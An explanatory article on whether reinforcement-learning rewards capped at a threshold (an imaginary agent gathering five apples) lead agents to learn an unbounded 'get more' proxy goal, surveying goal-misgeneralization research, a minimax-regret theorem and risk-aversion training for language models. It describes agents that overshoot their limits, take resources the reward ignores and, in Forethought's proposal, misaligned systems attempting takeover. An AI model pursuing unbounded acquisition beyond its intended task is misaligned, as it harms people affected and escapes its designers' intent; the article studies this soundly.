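# Whether training on capped objectives instills unbounded proxy goals

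## Capped objectives, proxy goals and the question at issue

A capped objective is a training reward that stops rising once some quantity reaches a threshold. Examples are "gather at least five apples" and "pass the tests". A sixth apple adds no reward, and neither does extra work on code that already passes. Designers often hope that an AI system trained this way will learn to stop when the job is done. But below the threshold, getting more is rewarded, so the system could instead learn a general tendency to get more, with no stopping point. That tendency would be a proxy goal, meaning a goal that led to good behavior in training but differs from the one the designers intended. Whether training produces it is an open question. No experiment appears to have trained a system on a capped reward and then measured how far it goes past the cap in unfamiliar situations, so most of the evidence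 is indirect.

### Rewards with a limit

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward, then repeats this in the new situation. One full run is an episode, and its total reward is the return. The policy is the system's rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. It is now usually a neural network, which the training algorithm adjusts to make actions followed by high returns more likely. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) gives a small example in which agents moved through mazes towards an object of a certain shape and color. Reaching the object gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, every other move gave a reward of −0.1, and episodes lasted at most 200 moves. An agent that arrives on its tenth move has a return of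 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and one that wanders until time runs out has a return of −20. The network learns only from pictures of the maze and these rewards, without a description of the task.

Now take an imaginary agent that gathers apples in a walled orchard. An episode lasts a fixed number of moves, and x is the number of apples in the agent's basket at the end. The designers need five apples and would like the agent to stop there. The clock keeps running after the fifth apple, so the agent has time to go on picking. With the threshold T = 5, the designers could pay it in several ways:

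- The step pays 1 if x ≥ T and 0 otherwise.
- The flat cap pays min(x, T), so each apple earns a point up to the fifth.
- A two-sided target penalizes both too few apples and too many. A simple version is −|x − T|.

| Apples at the end | Step | Flat cap | Two-sided target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 5 | −1 |
| 12 | 1 | 5 | −7 |

The step and the flat cap differ only below five apples, where the flat cap gives partial credit. Above five, both are level, so a basket of twelve gets the same reward as a basket of five. Only the two-sided target penalizes overshoot (getting more than the threshold requires). The step is common in practice. Brown and Young list reinforcement learning against "verifiable rewards" among the usual training stages of frontier AI systems, and a check that a program either passes or fails is a step.

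A reward can also have an upper bound but never stop rising. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which proposes training AI systems to place diminishing value on resources, recommends the utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is wealth and α sets how fast the value of extra wealth falls off. This function always rises but never reaches 1. With α = 0.01, going from nothing to $100 adds about 0.63, and going from $1,000 to $1,100 adds about 0.00003. An agent with this utility function always has some reason to take more, however small, whereas an agent under the flat cap has none once it has five apples.

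### Why designers want a limit

The idea that a sensible agent looks for a good enough outcome is older than machine learning. The economist Herbert Simon called it satisficing. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) describes it as aiming for a range of acceptable outcomes and acting differently once that range is reached. A maximizer has no point at which its behavior changes in this way.

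Capped objectives are appealing in AI safety because an agent with a limited goal has little reason to take extreme measures. *Mild optimization*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, gives the example of a powerful system that is asked to paint one car pink and stops after doing so, instead of filling galaxies with pink cars. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* applies the idea to preferences that nobody intended. If such a preference takes few resources to satisfy, it need not be dangerous in itself, much as a person can get hungry and still be good if they don't have to steal to eat.

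A well-known objection to capped objectives is that an agent can overshoot even when its utility function has the right limit. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* describes the enchanted broomstick from Disney's "sorcerer's apprentice" with a utility of 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 percent full by one o'clock, and 0 otherwise. The broomstick maximizes expected utility, but it can never be completely certain that the cauldron is full, because its cameras or memory might be faulty. Each extra bucket slightly raises the probability of success, so it keeps pouring until the workshop floods. The worry about capped training rewards is a separate one, that the policy may never acquire the limit.

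### The worry, step by step

For the apple gatherer under a flat cap or a step, it runs as follows.

1. Early in training the agent is clumsy and usually ends an episode with fewer than five apples. In that range more picking helps. Under the flat cap each extra apple pays directly, and under the step it improves the odds of reaching five.
2. The training algorithm therefore reinforces whatever brings in more apples, such as heading for the fullest tree and wasting no moves.
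3. The policy absorbs "get more apples" as its general tendency. By the time it regularly reaches five, the reward has gone level, and a sixth apple neither raises nor lowers the return. Nothing in the reward itself pushes the tendency back out.
4. Outside training the agent meets an orchard with more apples, or has more time, and it does not stop at five.

Steps 1 and 2 are hardly controversial for an agent that starts out unskilled. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) observed this in a tree-chopping agent. Until it became competent, it always had an incentive to chop better, so its early experience fitted "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" equally well.

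The argument could fail at step 3. A policy that picks until it has five apples and then stands still also earns full reward, and nothing so far explains why training should find the greedy policy instead. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares offer a reason in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that pushing on the world in some direction is a simpler and more stable structure for planning than pushing a little and not too much. But they intend this as a prediction about superintelligent systems and support it with informal argument and an appeal to past research, not an experiment, so it can't settle what a small network does in an orchard.

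Step 4 also doesn't specify how far the agent would overshoot. An agent that brings home seven apples and one that strips every orchard it can reach have both overshot, but only the second would be alarming.

### Reward, training behavior and behavior elsewhere

Discussions of bounded goals tend to conflate what the reward function rewards, what the policy does in training, and what the policy does in new situations. A fact about one of these does not establish the others. For example, min(x, 5) gives no extra reward for a sixth apple, but that does not determine whether the agent picks one in ordinary training, let alone in an orchard ten times the size.

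In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) use the term "Objective Satisfaction Assumption" for the belief that training yields models that satisfy the objective the developers specified. They argue that this assumption fails under realistic conditions because approximation, estimation and optimization all introduce errors.

An experiment with a bounded reward shows how wide the gap can be, even within training. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square, and added a second reward modeled on appetite. The agent had three artificial needs, each a number between 0 and 1. The drive D was the sum of their squares, and each step paid the amount by which D fell. Over an episode of n steps these payments telescope:

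(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (Dₙ₋₁ − Dₙ) = D₀ − Dₙ

Each need started at 0.5, so D₀ was 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, and no policy could earn more than 0.75 from relief. Metoyer then gave the agents an action that set all three needs to zero at once. The agents learned to solve the task in 71 of 80 training runs without that action and in 2 of 80 with it.

The reward did not favor giving up on the door. Metoyer later checked 200 sampled layouts and found that each had a solution that returned more than 0.75, the most an agent could get without solving the task. The learner failed to find these solutions. Its choices stayed close to random, so the result is not evidence that it learned to seek more. The result does undermine the inference that an agent with a capped reward will behave moderately and get its job done.

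### Goal misgeneralization

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define goal misgeneralization as what happens when an agent in a changed environment gets low reward because it still acts capably but appears to optimize some other reward. They call the training reward R the intended objective and the apparent one, R′, the behavioral objective. They also gave the first empirical demonstrations. In one, a game-playing agent had learned to collect a coin at the end of a level, but in a changed environment it ran to the end and ignored the coin. Goal misgeneralization differs from a loss of capabilities, in which an agent in a new maze might bump into walls instead of walking capably to the wrong place.

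To make "appears to optimize" precise, they compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what the agent did:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

The upper line is the probability of seeing τ from an optimizer of some reward function R, averaged over possible reward functions with prior weights η_agt. The lower line is the corresponding probability for "devices", which are fixed policies with no particular objective. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) is larger than p_dev(τ) on average. This test worked as intended in a small gridworld. It gave a 0.9999 probability of being an agent to a policy that reliably went to the goal's old location, and a 0.07 probability to one that got stuck after its starting point changed. Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation quickly becomes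 intractable in larger environments, so in practice researchers propose a plausible proxy goal and check whether the behavior fits it.

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization without reference to reinforcement learning, so that it covers any learning system. They call a model's behavior consistent with a goal if one can view the behavior as performing that task well. Goal misgeneralization requires that, in the new setting, the model has the capabilities needed for the intended goal, but its behavior is consistent with a different goal and not with the intended one. They count a model as capable of a task if quick tuning, such as a little extra training, would make it do the task well.

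Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the model is capable of the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues do not require this, and the difference matters a good deal for capped objectives. Suppose the apple gatherer's network picks apples competently but has never learned to keep count, and could not stop at five without learning to count from scratch. If its picking lowers its reward in the new orchard, Langosco and colleagues would call this goal misgeneralization, while Shah and colleagues would call it a failure of capability. It is therefore worth testing whether an agent can tell five apples from six before concluding that its goal is to gather more of them.

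Neither definition depends on what happens inside the network. Langosco and colleagues use "goal" for goal-directed behavior, and Shah and colleagues state that a model needs neither an internal representation of a goal nor a desire to pursue it. Goals defined this way can still help predict what an agent will do. Brown and Young trained 108 agents, each on one goal object or on two in succession, and then offered them pairs of objects, many of them new. They gave every object a score for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90 percent of held-out pairs.

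Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) show formally why good training results don't guarantee good behavior elsewhere. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, they call a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same optimal policies in every training situation. They prove that if the objectives diverge badly in other situations, and the training method may produce any policy that is optimal in training, then it may produce one that pursues the wrong objective in those other situations. For the apple gatherer, the simplest such case is an orchard that never holds more than five apples. There min(x, 5) always equals x, so no amount of training can distinguish "up to five" from "as many as possible". The theorem establishes only that the bad outcome is possible, not how often it occurs.

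All of these definitions have a problem with the flat cap, because each requires the policy to do badly on the intended objective in the new situation. If the intended objective is min(x, 5) itself and there is no penalty for picking, an agent that comes back with twelve apples scores five out of five, so its behavior doesn't meet any of the definitions.

One reply is that the designers wanted the agent to stop but left that out of the reward, so the reward is partly at fault. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this problem, reward misspecification, from goal misgeneralization. A model with a misspecified reward behaves in unintended ways and still scores highly, whereas a model that has misgeneralized its goal scores poorly. The other reply is to look for situations where taking too many apples lowers the score under the same reward. Suppose the agent has a weaker basket that splits under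 the ninth apple and spills everything. The policy that stops at five still earns 5, while the policy that grabs all it can ends the episode with an empty basket and earns 0. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls game levels that separate two goals in this way distinguishing levels. The designers need a different reward if theirs leaves out the wish to stop, but if excess would lower the score and the agent never met a weak basket in training, they can keep the reward and change the episodes.

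## When a capped reward fails to correct a preference for more

Suppose an agent's reward is capped at five apples. If its basket splits under the ninth apple, the agent has a reason to stop picking, but most orchards have no such basket. When the basket is sturdy and picking carries no penalty, a greedy policy that takes every apple in reach earns as much as one that stops at five, so even a million such episodes provide no evidence against the greedy policy.

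From here on, we divide the flat-cap reward by five, so it becomes min(x, 5)/5 and a full score is 1.

### Why free overshoot never lowers the score

In a real orchard the count involves some luck, since apples fall and branches break. So let X be the random number of apples that a policy brings home. Its average reward before dividing by five is

E[min(X, 5)] = P(X ≥ 1) + P(X ≥ 2) + P(X ≥ 3) + P(X ≥ 4) + P(X ≥ 5)

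The expected reward, capped at five apples, is the chance of getting at least one apple, plus the chance of getting at least two, and so on up to five. Suppose that for every k, the greedy policy is at least as likely as any other policy to collect k apples or more, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance. Each of the five terms is then at least as large for the greedy policy as for any other, so no other policy can have a higher expected capped reward.

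The same holds for the step reward, whose average is the last term, P(X ≥ 5), and for any other reward that never falls as x rises. A policy that reliably gets as much as possible is optimal under all of them, whatever the threshold and however the designers assign partial credit below it.

Making the reward more accurate doesn't help either. In the orchard, min(x, 5)/5 can be free of error and still give no information about the sixth apple. Friedl and colleagues prove a parallel result about training an AI system to report its beliefs honestly. Even if the feedback in training is always correct, a training method that is indifferent between fully capable agents may produce one that gives the answers evaluators would accept instead of the answers it believes. One of their examples is a weather reporter whose developers can check its answers about temperature and rainfall but have no instrument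 for sunshine, so they can't reward accurate answers about it. The apple designers are better off because they can count a sixth apple, but they chose not to reward it.

### Distinguishing and non-distinguishing episodes

Whether an episode can correct a proxy goal depends on how the goal's best policies score in it under the intended reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* makes this precise for "levels", the particular layouts in which a game can start. Since each episode plays out in one level, the definitions carry over to episodes:

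- An episode is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal under the proxy goal is also optimal under the intended goal.
- An episode is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal under the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return under the intended goal.

If C = 0, pursuing the proxy goal in an episode either loses no reward or loses more than C. If C is larger, there can also be episodes where pursuing it loses some reward, but no more than C.

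Here the intended goal is the capped reward minus any penalties in the episode, and the proxy goal is "more", or as many apples as possible. The first of three example orchards has four apples. The second has twelve, with no penalty for taking the surplus. The third also has twelve, but each apple taken past the fifth incurs a penalty of 0.05, say for the effort of carrying it.

| Orchard | Policy that stops at five | Policy that takes everything | Kind of episode |
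|---|---|---|---|
| 4 apples | takes 4, scores 0.8 | takes 4, scores 0.8 | non-distinguishing |
| 12 apples, surplus free | takes 5, scores 1 | takes 12, scores 1 | non-distinguishing |
| 12 apples, 0.05 for each past the fifth | takes 5, scores 1 | takes 12, scores 0.65 | distinguishing |

In the third orchard, the greedy policy loses 0.05 of reward for each of seven surplus apples, so it scores 1 − 7 × 0.05 = 0.65. This is 0.35 short of 1, so the episode is C-distinguishing for any C below 0.35.

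The second orchard matters most for capped objectives. The episode is non-distinguishing because the definition concerns only scores, even though anyone watching could tell the two policies apart by seeing one agent stand still while the other remains up a tree. A designer who looks only at training scores, as designers often do, would have no sign that the agent overshoots.

Under these definitions, a reward for "more" can correct an agent that stops too early, but a flat cap with no penalty for overshooting can't correct one that stops too late. Suppose the designers had wanted as many apples as possible and were worried about an agent that stops at five. The orchard with twelve free apples would then be distinguishing, because stopping at five would lose seven apples' worth of reward. The asymmetry comes from the shape of the reward, so it would remain with a perfect learner and unlimited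 training.

### When costly episodes are rare

Real training usually mixes many situations, and in some of them overshooting will reduce the reward. Suppose a fraction *a* of the episodes resemble the third orchard and the rest resemble the other two. The greedy policy loses 0.35 in each episode of the first kind and nothing in the rest, so it loses 0.35*a* on average.

Training rarely ends at the exact optimum. If it ends somewhere within 0.01 of the best possible average score, the greedy policy can survive as long as

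0.35a ≤ 0.01, which means a ≤ 0.0286

or about 2.9 percent. Out of every thousand training episodes, 28 could penalize greed and the finished agent might still be greedy. Training that ends within 0.001 of the optimum brings the limit down to about 0.29 percent.

The designers need some episodes in which a preference for more reduces the reward, and the number they need therefore depends on the size of the reduction. With twelve apples and a tolerance of 0.01, the limits are as follows.

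| What the surplus costs | Loss from taking everything | Largest share of such episodes that greed can survive |
|---|---|---|
| The basket breaks and all is lost | 1 | 1% |
| 0.05 per surplus apple | 0.35 | 2.9% |
| 0.01 per surplus apple | 0.07 | 14% |
| 0.001 per surplus apple | 0.007 | 100% |

In the last row, every episode is distinguishing, yet the greedy policy is still within the tolerance. A very small penalty makes the stopping policy optimal and the greedy policy suboptimal, but it may not be enough for training to produce the stopping policy.

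Theorem 1 of *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* generalizes this calculation. It assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that training may end with any policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. In training, a share α of the episodes is C-distinguishing and the rest are non-distinguishing. After deployment, the C-distinguishing share rises to β. The theorem states that if α ≤ ε, training may end with a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment but falls more than βC short of the best possible return there under the intended goal.

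The proof constructs such a policy by having it pursue the proxy goal everywhere. Where several policies are equally good for the proxy goal in a distinguishing episode, the construction picks one that does badly under the intended goal. In training, this policy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing episodes, because anything optimal for the proxy goal is optimal there for the intended goal too. In each distinguishing episode it can lose at most 1, the whole range of the return. So

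loss in training ≤ (1 − α) × 0 + α × 1 = α ≤ ε

and the policy is among those that training may end with. In deployment it loses more than C in each distinguishing episode, and these make up a share β, so

loss in deployment > βC

The theorem's condition corresponds to the first row of the table, where greed loses the entire reward for an episode and can survive up to a share of 1 percent. In the other rows, greed loses less per episode and can survive at higher shares than the theorem guarantees.

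Suppose ε = 0.01 and 1 percent of the training orchards have a penalty of 0.05 for each surplus apple. The greedy policy loses 0.0035 on average in training, which would be barely visible on a training curve. If every orchard after deployment has the same penalty, the policy loses 0.35, a hundred times as much. If overshoot was never penalized in training, then α = 0 and the theorem applies even with ε = 0, so an agent trained to the exact optimum can still be greedy.

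The theorem shows that a learner could acquire the wrong goal, but not how likely this is, since the policies within ε of the optimum always include the one that stops at five, which loses no reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* states that it does not model inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some solutions over others that fit equally well. Its maze experiments did produce agents with the wrong goal when episodes that distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one were rare, and its second theorem shows that training against the worst-case episodes would prevent this in the ideal case. But that remedy needs episodes in which the proxy goal scores badly, and there are none under a flat cap when overshooting is reliable and carries no penalty.

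### Risk as an exception

The argument that greed never lowers the score holds only if the greedy policy is at least as likely as any other to reach each count. This condition can fail when the agent can gamble. Suppose it must choose between a tree with a certain six apples and a rotten tree with an even chance of twenty apples or none.

The average number of apples from a tree is the sum, described earlier, of the chances of getting at least k apples for each k. That chance is 1 for every k up to six for the safe tree and 0.5 for every k up to twenty for the rotten tree, so the averages are 6 and 10. The flat cap adds up only the first five chances and divides by five, which gives 1 for the safe tree and 0.5 for the rotten one. An agent that wants the most apples on average will therefore choose the rotten tree, and its reward under the flat cap will be 0.5 lower than if it had chosen the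 safe tree.

This episode distinguishes a greedy agent from one that isn't, even though surplus apples still carry no penalty. The greedy agent loses expected reward because it accepts an even chance of coming home with nothing for the sake of apples that earn no reward. By the same arithmetic as before, this kind of greed can survive training to within 0.01 of the optimum only if such choices arise in no more than 2 percent of episodes.

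Forethought proposes something close to this as a training method, called Resource Lottery Training. The AI system chooses between, for example, $4 for sure and a 50% chance of $10, and training favors the choice that fits a utility function with diminishing returns. The developers then run the lottery and let the system spend what it wins, subject to some vetting. This is meant to make a misaligned system prefer a modest, fairly safe payment to a risky attempt at taking over. The proposal tries to shape the system's desire for resources rather than remove it. Forethought thinks removing it may be very hard, because AI systems need resources for many of their training tasks and training is likely to reinforce getting them.

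A gamble can separate the two goals only if the quantity has at least three possible values. If every tree gives either twenty apples or none, the flat cap and "more" both favor the tree with the better chance of twenty. Forethought describes the same difficulty for tasks with a pass-or-fail reward, in a scheme that pays the AI system according to its return. Two possible returns mean two possible payments, so any system that prefers the higher payment will maximize its chance of getting it, whatever its attitude to risk. A length penalty would restore a real choice between a short answer that might fail and a long answer that would probably succeed, because the short answer would earn a higher return if both succeeded. Letting the system bet on its own success would also restore a real choice.

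A gamble also rules out only some preferences for more. The agent that chose the rotten tree values the twentieth apple as much as the first. Another agent might value each further apple a little less but never stop wanting more, for instance with utility √x for x apples. It gets √6 ≈ 2.45 from the safe tree and an average of 0.5 × √20 ≈ 2.24 from the rotten one, so it picks the safe tree, as an agent with a true cap would. To distinguish the square-root agent from the capped one, the designers need a different gamble, such as six apples for certain against an even chance of four or a hundred. Under the capped reward, the safe option is worth 1 and the gamble is worth 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9. The square-root agent takes the gamble because it gets 2.45 from the safe option and an average of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 from the gamble. But the wrong choice now loses only 0.1 in reward, so such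 gambles would need to make up more than 10 percent of training for the square-root agent's average loss to exceed the 0.01 tolerance.

### What language models learn from gambles

Experiments on language models suggest that a model can learn to value further gains less, although none of them used a capped reward. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose cautiously at low stakes, then tested them at astronomically high stakes. Their main model took the safe option 2 percent of the time before training, about 70 percent after training on worked answers, and 52 percent after training on pairs of better and worse answers. This shift is large given that the stakes differed by up to 98 orders of magnitude, but Zhang and colleagues do not consider it consistent enough for a reliable failsafe.

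The target in this work was a utility function that keeps rising, the u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw) from the previous section, with α = 0.01 per dollar. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, work out what it implies using the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed sum that the agent finds exactly as good as a gamble. For an even chance of $100 or nothing it is

−100 × ln(0.5 × e^(−1) + 0.5) ≈ $38

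so the agent accepts a sure $40 instead of the gamble. But it also prefers a 75 percent chance of $600 to a sure $5, and the same formula puts that gamble's certainty equivalent at about $138. An agent whose reward was flat above $5 would take the sure $5, since it would score 1 for the sure sum and only 0.75 for the gamble.

Dhoot and colleagues also found that models can learn caution in one format and fail to show it in another. They took models trained on Zhang and colleagues' multiple-choice gambles and gave them a budget to divide freely. These models often put the whole budget on the gamble. Dhoot and colleagues' own method was to train models on a written description of a risk-averse character, using open-ended situations without menus of options. When the format changed, the two Qwen models trained this way made the target choice in 90 and 95 percent of cases, compared with 46 to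 57 percent for those trained on the menus. For the two Gemma models, training on the menus worked as well or better.

The larger Gemma model had a different problem: it was too cautious on every question designed to check whether it had learned the right degree of caution. That kind of error could matter a great deal for a capped objective, because the agent has to learn both that further gains are worth less and where the limit lies. These models also learned from text that showed or described the right choice. An apple gatherer would have to infer it from rewards, and a lucky trip to the rotten tree gives exactly the same reward as a trip to the safe one. It would need many episodes to find that the rotten tree gives half the reward on average.

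### Other things that make overshoot costly

Designers can penalize excess directly, as the two-sided target does, but excess often lowers the return even when nobody planned a penalty. Time discounting can have this effect. Many training methods multiply a reward received on move s by γ^(s − 1), where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less. In the Keys and Chests game from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, a mouse in a maze collects keys and earns 1 for each chest it opens, and every chest uses up a key. With ten keys and three chests, the fourth key is useless, like the sixth apple. But a mouse that goes out of its way to collect all ten keys before opening any chests also receives its rewards later. If γ is 0.99 and the detour takes 30 moves, the return falls to 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74 of what it would have been.

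This penalty doesn't always apply. If the surplus keys lie on the way to the chests, picking them up takes no extra time. The game also ends once the mouse has opened as many chests as it can, so a mouse that would go on to collect the leftover keys never gets the chance, and training can't discourage that behavior.

In the apple orchard, discounting may not penalize a preference for more apples. If the agent receives its reward after a fixed number of moves, discounting reduces that reward equally for every policy. Suppose the designers instead give the full reward of 1 as soon as the fifth apple is in the basket. If the agent picks its nearest five apples and then carries on, the later apples don't change its reward. Discounting matters only if wanting more apples changes the agent's route to the first five. Say that a small tree nearby would give the agent its fifth apple on move 10, a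 large tree far away would do so on move 40, and there isn't time for both. With γ = 0.99, the discounted reward is 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.91 for the small tree and 0.99³⁹ ≈ 0.68 for the large one, so heading for the bigger harvest reduces it by about 0.24.

Penalizing effort has a more direct effect, because it can make picking a sixth apple lower the reward. Brown and Young's mazes subtracted 0.1 from the reward for every move. In the orchard, a penalty of 0.01 per move would be enough if each surplus apple took five moves to pick, since that adds up to the 0.05 per apple used in the third orchard. For language models, the length penalties that Forethought describes as common have a similar effect. If a model fixes the code and then rewrites three other files, its response is longer, so it scores slightly lower than if it had stopped. The difference depends on the size of the penalty, and the last row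 of the earlier table shows that a tiny one may not be enough.

Competing tasks can have the same effect without an explicit penalty. Suppose the agent also earns reward for watering the trees, and could earn 0.05 by watering in the time it takes to pick one apple. Picking seven surplus apples then means forgoing 0.35, the same amount it loses in the third orchard. But this works only while the other task still earns reward. If the reward for watering is also capped and the agent has reached that cap, spending time on surplus apples no longer reduces its total reward.

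However, the reward favors taking extra apples if the agent sometimes drops or miscounts them, because a few extra raise its chance of ending up with five.

### A preference for more that gives way to any cost

Costs and gambles can show that a policy is wrong to take everything regardless, but they can't rule out an agent that first secures the best score it can under the reward, costs included, and then takes any further apples that are free. This agent stops at five apples in the third orchard, where a sixth would cost 0.05, and it picks the safe tree over the rotten one. In the orchard with twelve free apples, it takes all twelve.

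This policy departs from the stopping policy only when doing so leaves the score unchanged, so it is exactly optimal no matter how many gambles the designers add, or how many episodes in which taking a surplus apple lowers the score. By the report's definitions, every episode is non-distinguishing for this policy's goal. The policy is also more complicated than "take everything", since the agent has to recognize when taking a surplus apple won't lower the score, and a learner might never arrive at it.

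An agent like this would do no worse than the stopping policy on anything the reward measures, but it could cause harm that the reward leaves out. If the apples in a new orchard belong to a neighbor and nothing in the reward reflects that, the agent will see no drawback to picking them and take them all. It could also pass every test of restraint in a training orchard where picking is slow, then pick too many once it has a faster arm, because it learned to stop when picking more has a drawback rather than to stop at five.

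## What inclines a learner towards "more" or towards the limit

In an orchard with twelve free apples, an agent that stops at five and an agent that takes all twelve earn the same reward. The outcome of training then depends on the learner's network, its training algorithm and the order in which it picks up skills. Four tendencies could favor "more". A rule without a limit may be simpler, progress gives feedback more often than success does, a beginner practices getting more long before it reaches the limit, and many networks continue a trend past the end of their training data. Experiments in other settings support most of these tendencies, but none used an agent with a capped reward, so applying their results to the orchard is conjecture.

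### Simplicity

An agent has to recognize apples and reach them whether it takes them all or stops at five, but to stop it also has to keep a count, compare it with a threshold and change its behavior. A learner that prefers simple solutions might therefore find "more" first. *The Inner Alignment Problem* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes a general version of this argument, without an experiment, about learned systems that search for ways to reach a goal. Many goals besides the intended one fit the training data, so some of them probably take less information to specify than the intended one.

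Networks measurably favour simple solutions. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites experiments in which networks learned simpler functions before complicated ones. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) links this preference to the ReLU, a common network component that passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. It also identifies shortcut learning, in which a network relies on an easy clue that works in training but not elsewhere, as a case where the preference does harm.

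Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) looked for the same leaning in reinforcement learning in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They trained a simulated mouse to find cheese on an open grid. In some episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. At first the mouse moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. Later it headed for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it could do so on the way. Finally it went straight to the cheese. The researchers measured the complexity of each stage with the local learning coefficient, λ, which is lower when more settings of the network's weights near the current one do almost equally well. Over 25 training runs, the coefficient averaged about 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third.

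They also derived a formula for an idealized learner that weighs performance against complexity. After n episodes, the learner favors the policy with the lowest value of

F = nG + λ log n

where G is the policy's regret, the amount by which its average return falls short of the best possible. For the two apple policies, the difference is

F(stop) − F(greedy) = n × [G(stop) − G(greedy)] + [λ(stop) − λ(greedy)] × log n

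When surplus apples are free, both regrets are zero and the first term disappears. The learner then favors whichever policy has the lower λ, and more episodes only strengthen that preference.

When taking surplus apples lowers the return, the first term favors stopping and eventually outweighs the second. Suppose the stopping policy's λ is higher by 100, about the difference between the mouse's first two stages. If greed lowers the return by 0.35 in every episode, the formula switches to the stopping policy after about 2,200 episodes. If it does so in only 1 percent of episodes, the switch takes about 366,000 episodes. These numbers are only illustrative, because Elliott and colleagues do not establish how closely ordinary training follows the idealized learner.

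It is also unclear whether stopping has the higher λ. The coefficient depends on how much the weights can change before the score drops, not on how long the rule is in English. Under a flat cap, the stopping rule can break down without lowering the score as long as the agent still gets its five apples, so the rule may add little or nothing to λ. Nobody seems to have measured the coefficient for a stopping policy and a greedy one.

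Experiments on color and shape give another reason for caution about what counts as simple. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, so color mattered more to it than shape. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape usually mattered more than color, although both teams trained networks on images with the same algorithm. If it is this hard to predict which of two visual features a network will pick up, the claim that "more" is simpler than "five" needs its own test.

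Elliott and colleagues extend the simplicity argument to agents trained in many environments. Acquiring resources helps in a lot of them, and a general habit of acquiring resources may be simpler to represent than a separate policy for each environment. They present this as a possibility, and their mouse experiment didn't test it.

### Frequent feedback

Langosco and colleagues list reasons why a proxy goal can be easier to learn than the intended one. It may use features that are simpler or that suit the network better, or it may be denser, so the agent gets feedback on it more often. Their example is evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who care more about food and love than about their number of descendants. They also cite earlier work by Singh and colleagues on agents with limited experience or computing power, which often earn more of the true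 reward when trained on a proxy.

Hubinger and colleagues explain that such proxies are useful because they save computation. A child who cared only about reproduction would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of having children twenty years later. Pain makes that calculation unnecessary. Similarly, an agent that likes apples doesn't have to work out at every tree how picking one more apple would affect its chance of ending the episode with five.

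Feedback can be frequent even under a step reward, which stays at zero until the fifth apple. Many training methods use a second network, the critic, to estimate the return the agent can still expect, and they reinforce actions that raise this estimate. Suppose a beginner always has a 70 percent chance of finding its next apple before time runs out. With k apples in the basket, its chance of reaching five is 0.7^(5−k).

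| Apples in the basket | Chance of reaching five | Gain from the latest apple |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | – |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 |

A critic that has learned these chances gives the agent positive feedback for each of the first five apples and none for the sixth.

Dense feedback explains why an agent would come to value apples and not only the final result. It doesn't explain why the agent would value them without limit, because "get apples until you have five" produces the same feedback on the way to five as "get apples". If the agent does value them without limit, the cause has to be something else, such as a bias towards simplicity or the order in which the agent learns things.

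### What the agent learns first

An unskilled agent rarely reaches the cap, so it has many chances to learn that apples are good before it has any to learn that five are enough. Hubinger and colleagues expect a system to become competent at pursuing proxies first and aligned with the intended goal later, if at all, because training adjusts each part of a network according to how much it helps given what the other parts already do. A part that counts apples, for example, doesn't help an agent that can't yet find five. The tree-chopping agent described earlier fits this pattern, since chopping faster was always better until it became good at chopping.

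Whether the early goal survives later training matters more. Brown and Young measured this most directly, in the 96 agents that they trained on two objects in succession, for three million steps per object. Preferences from the first stage survived the second, even for features that the new object didn't have. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents learned to value the second object's other feature much less than they would have otherwise. Swapping the order of the stages could significantly change an agent's final preferences.

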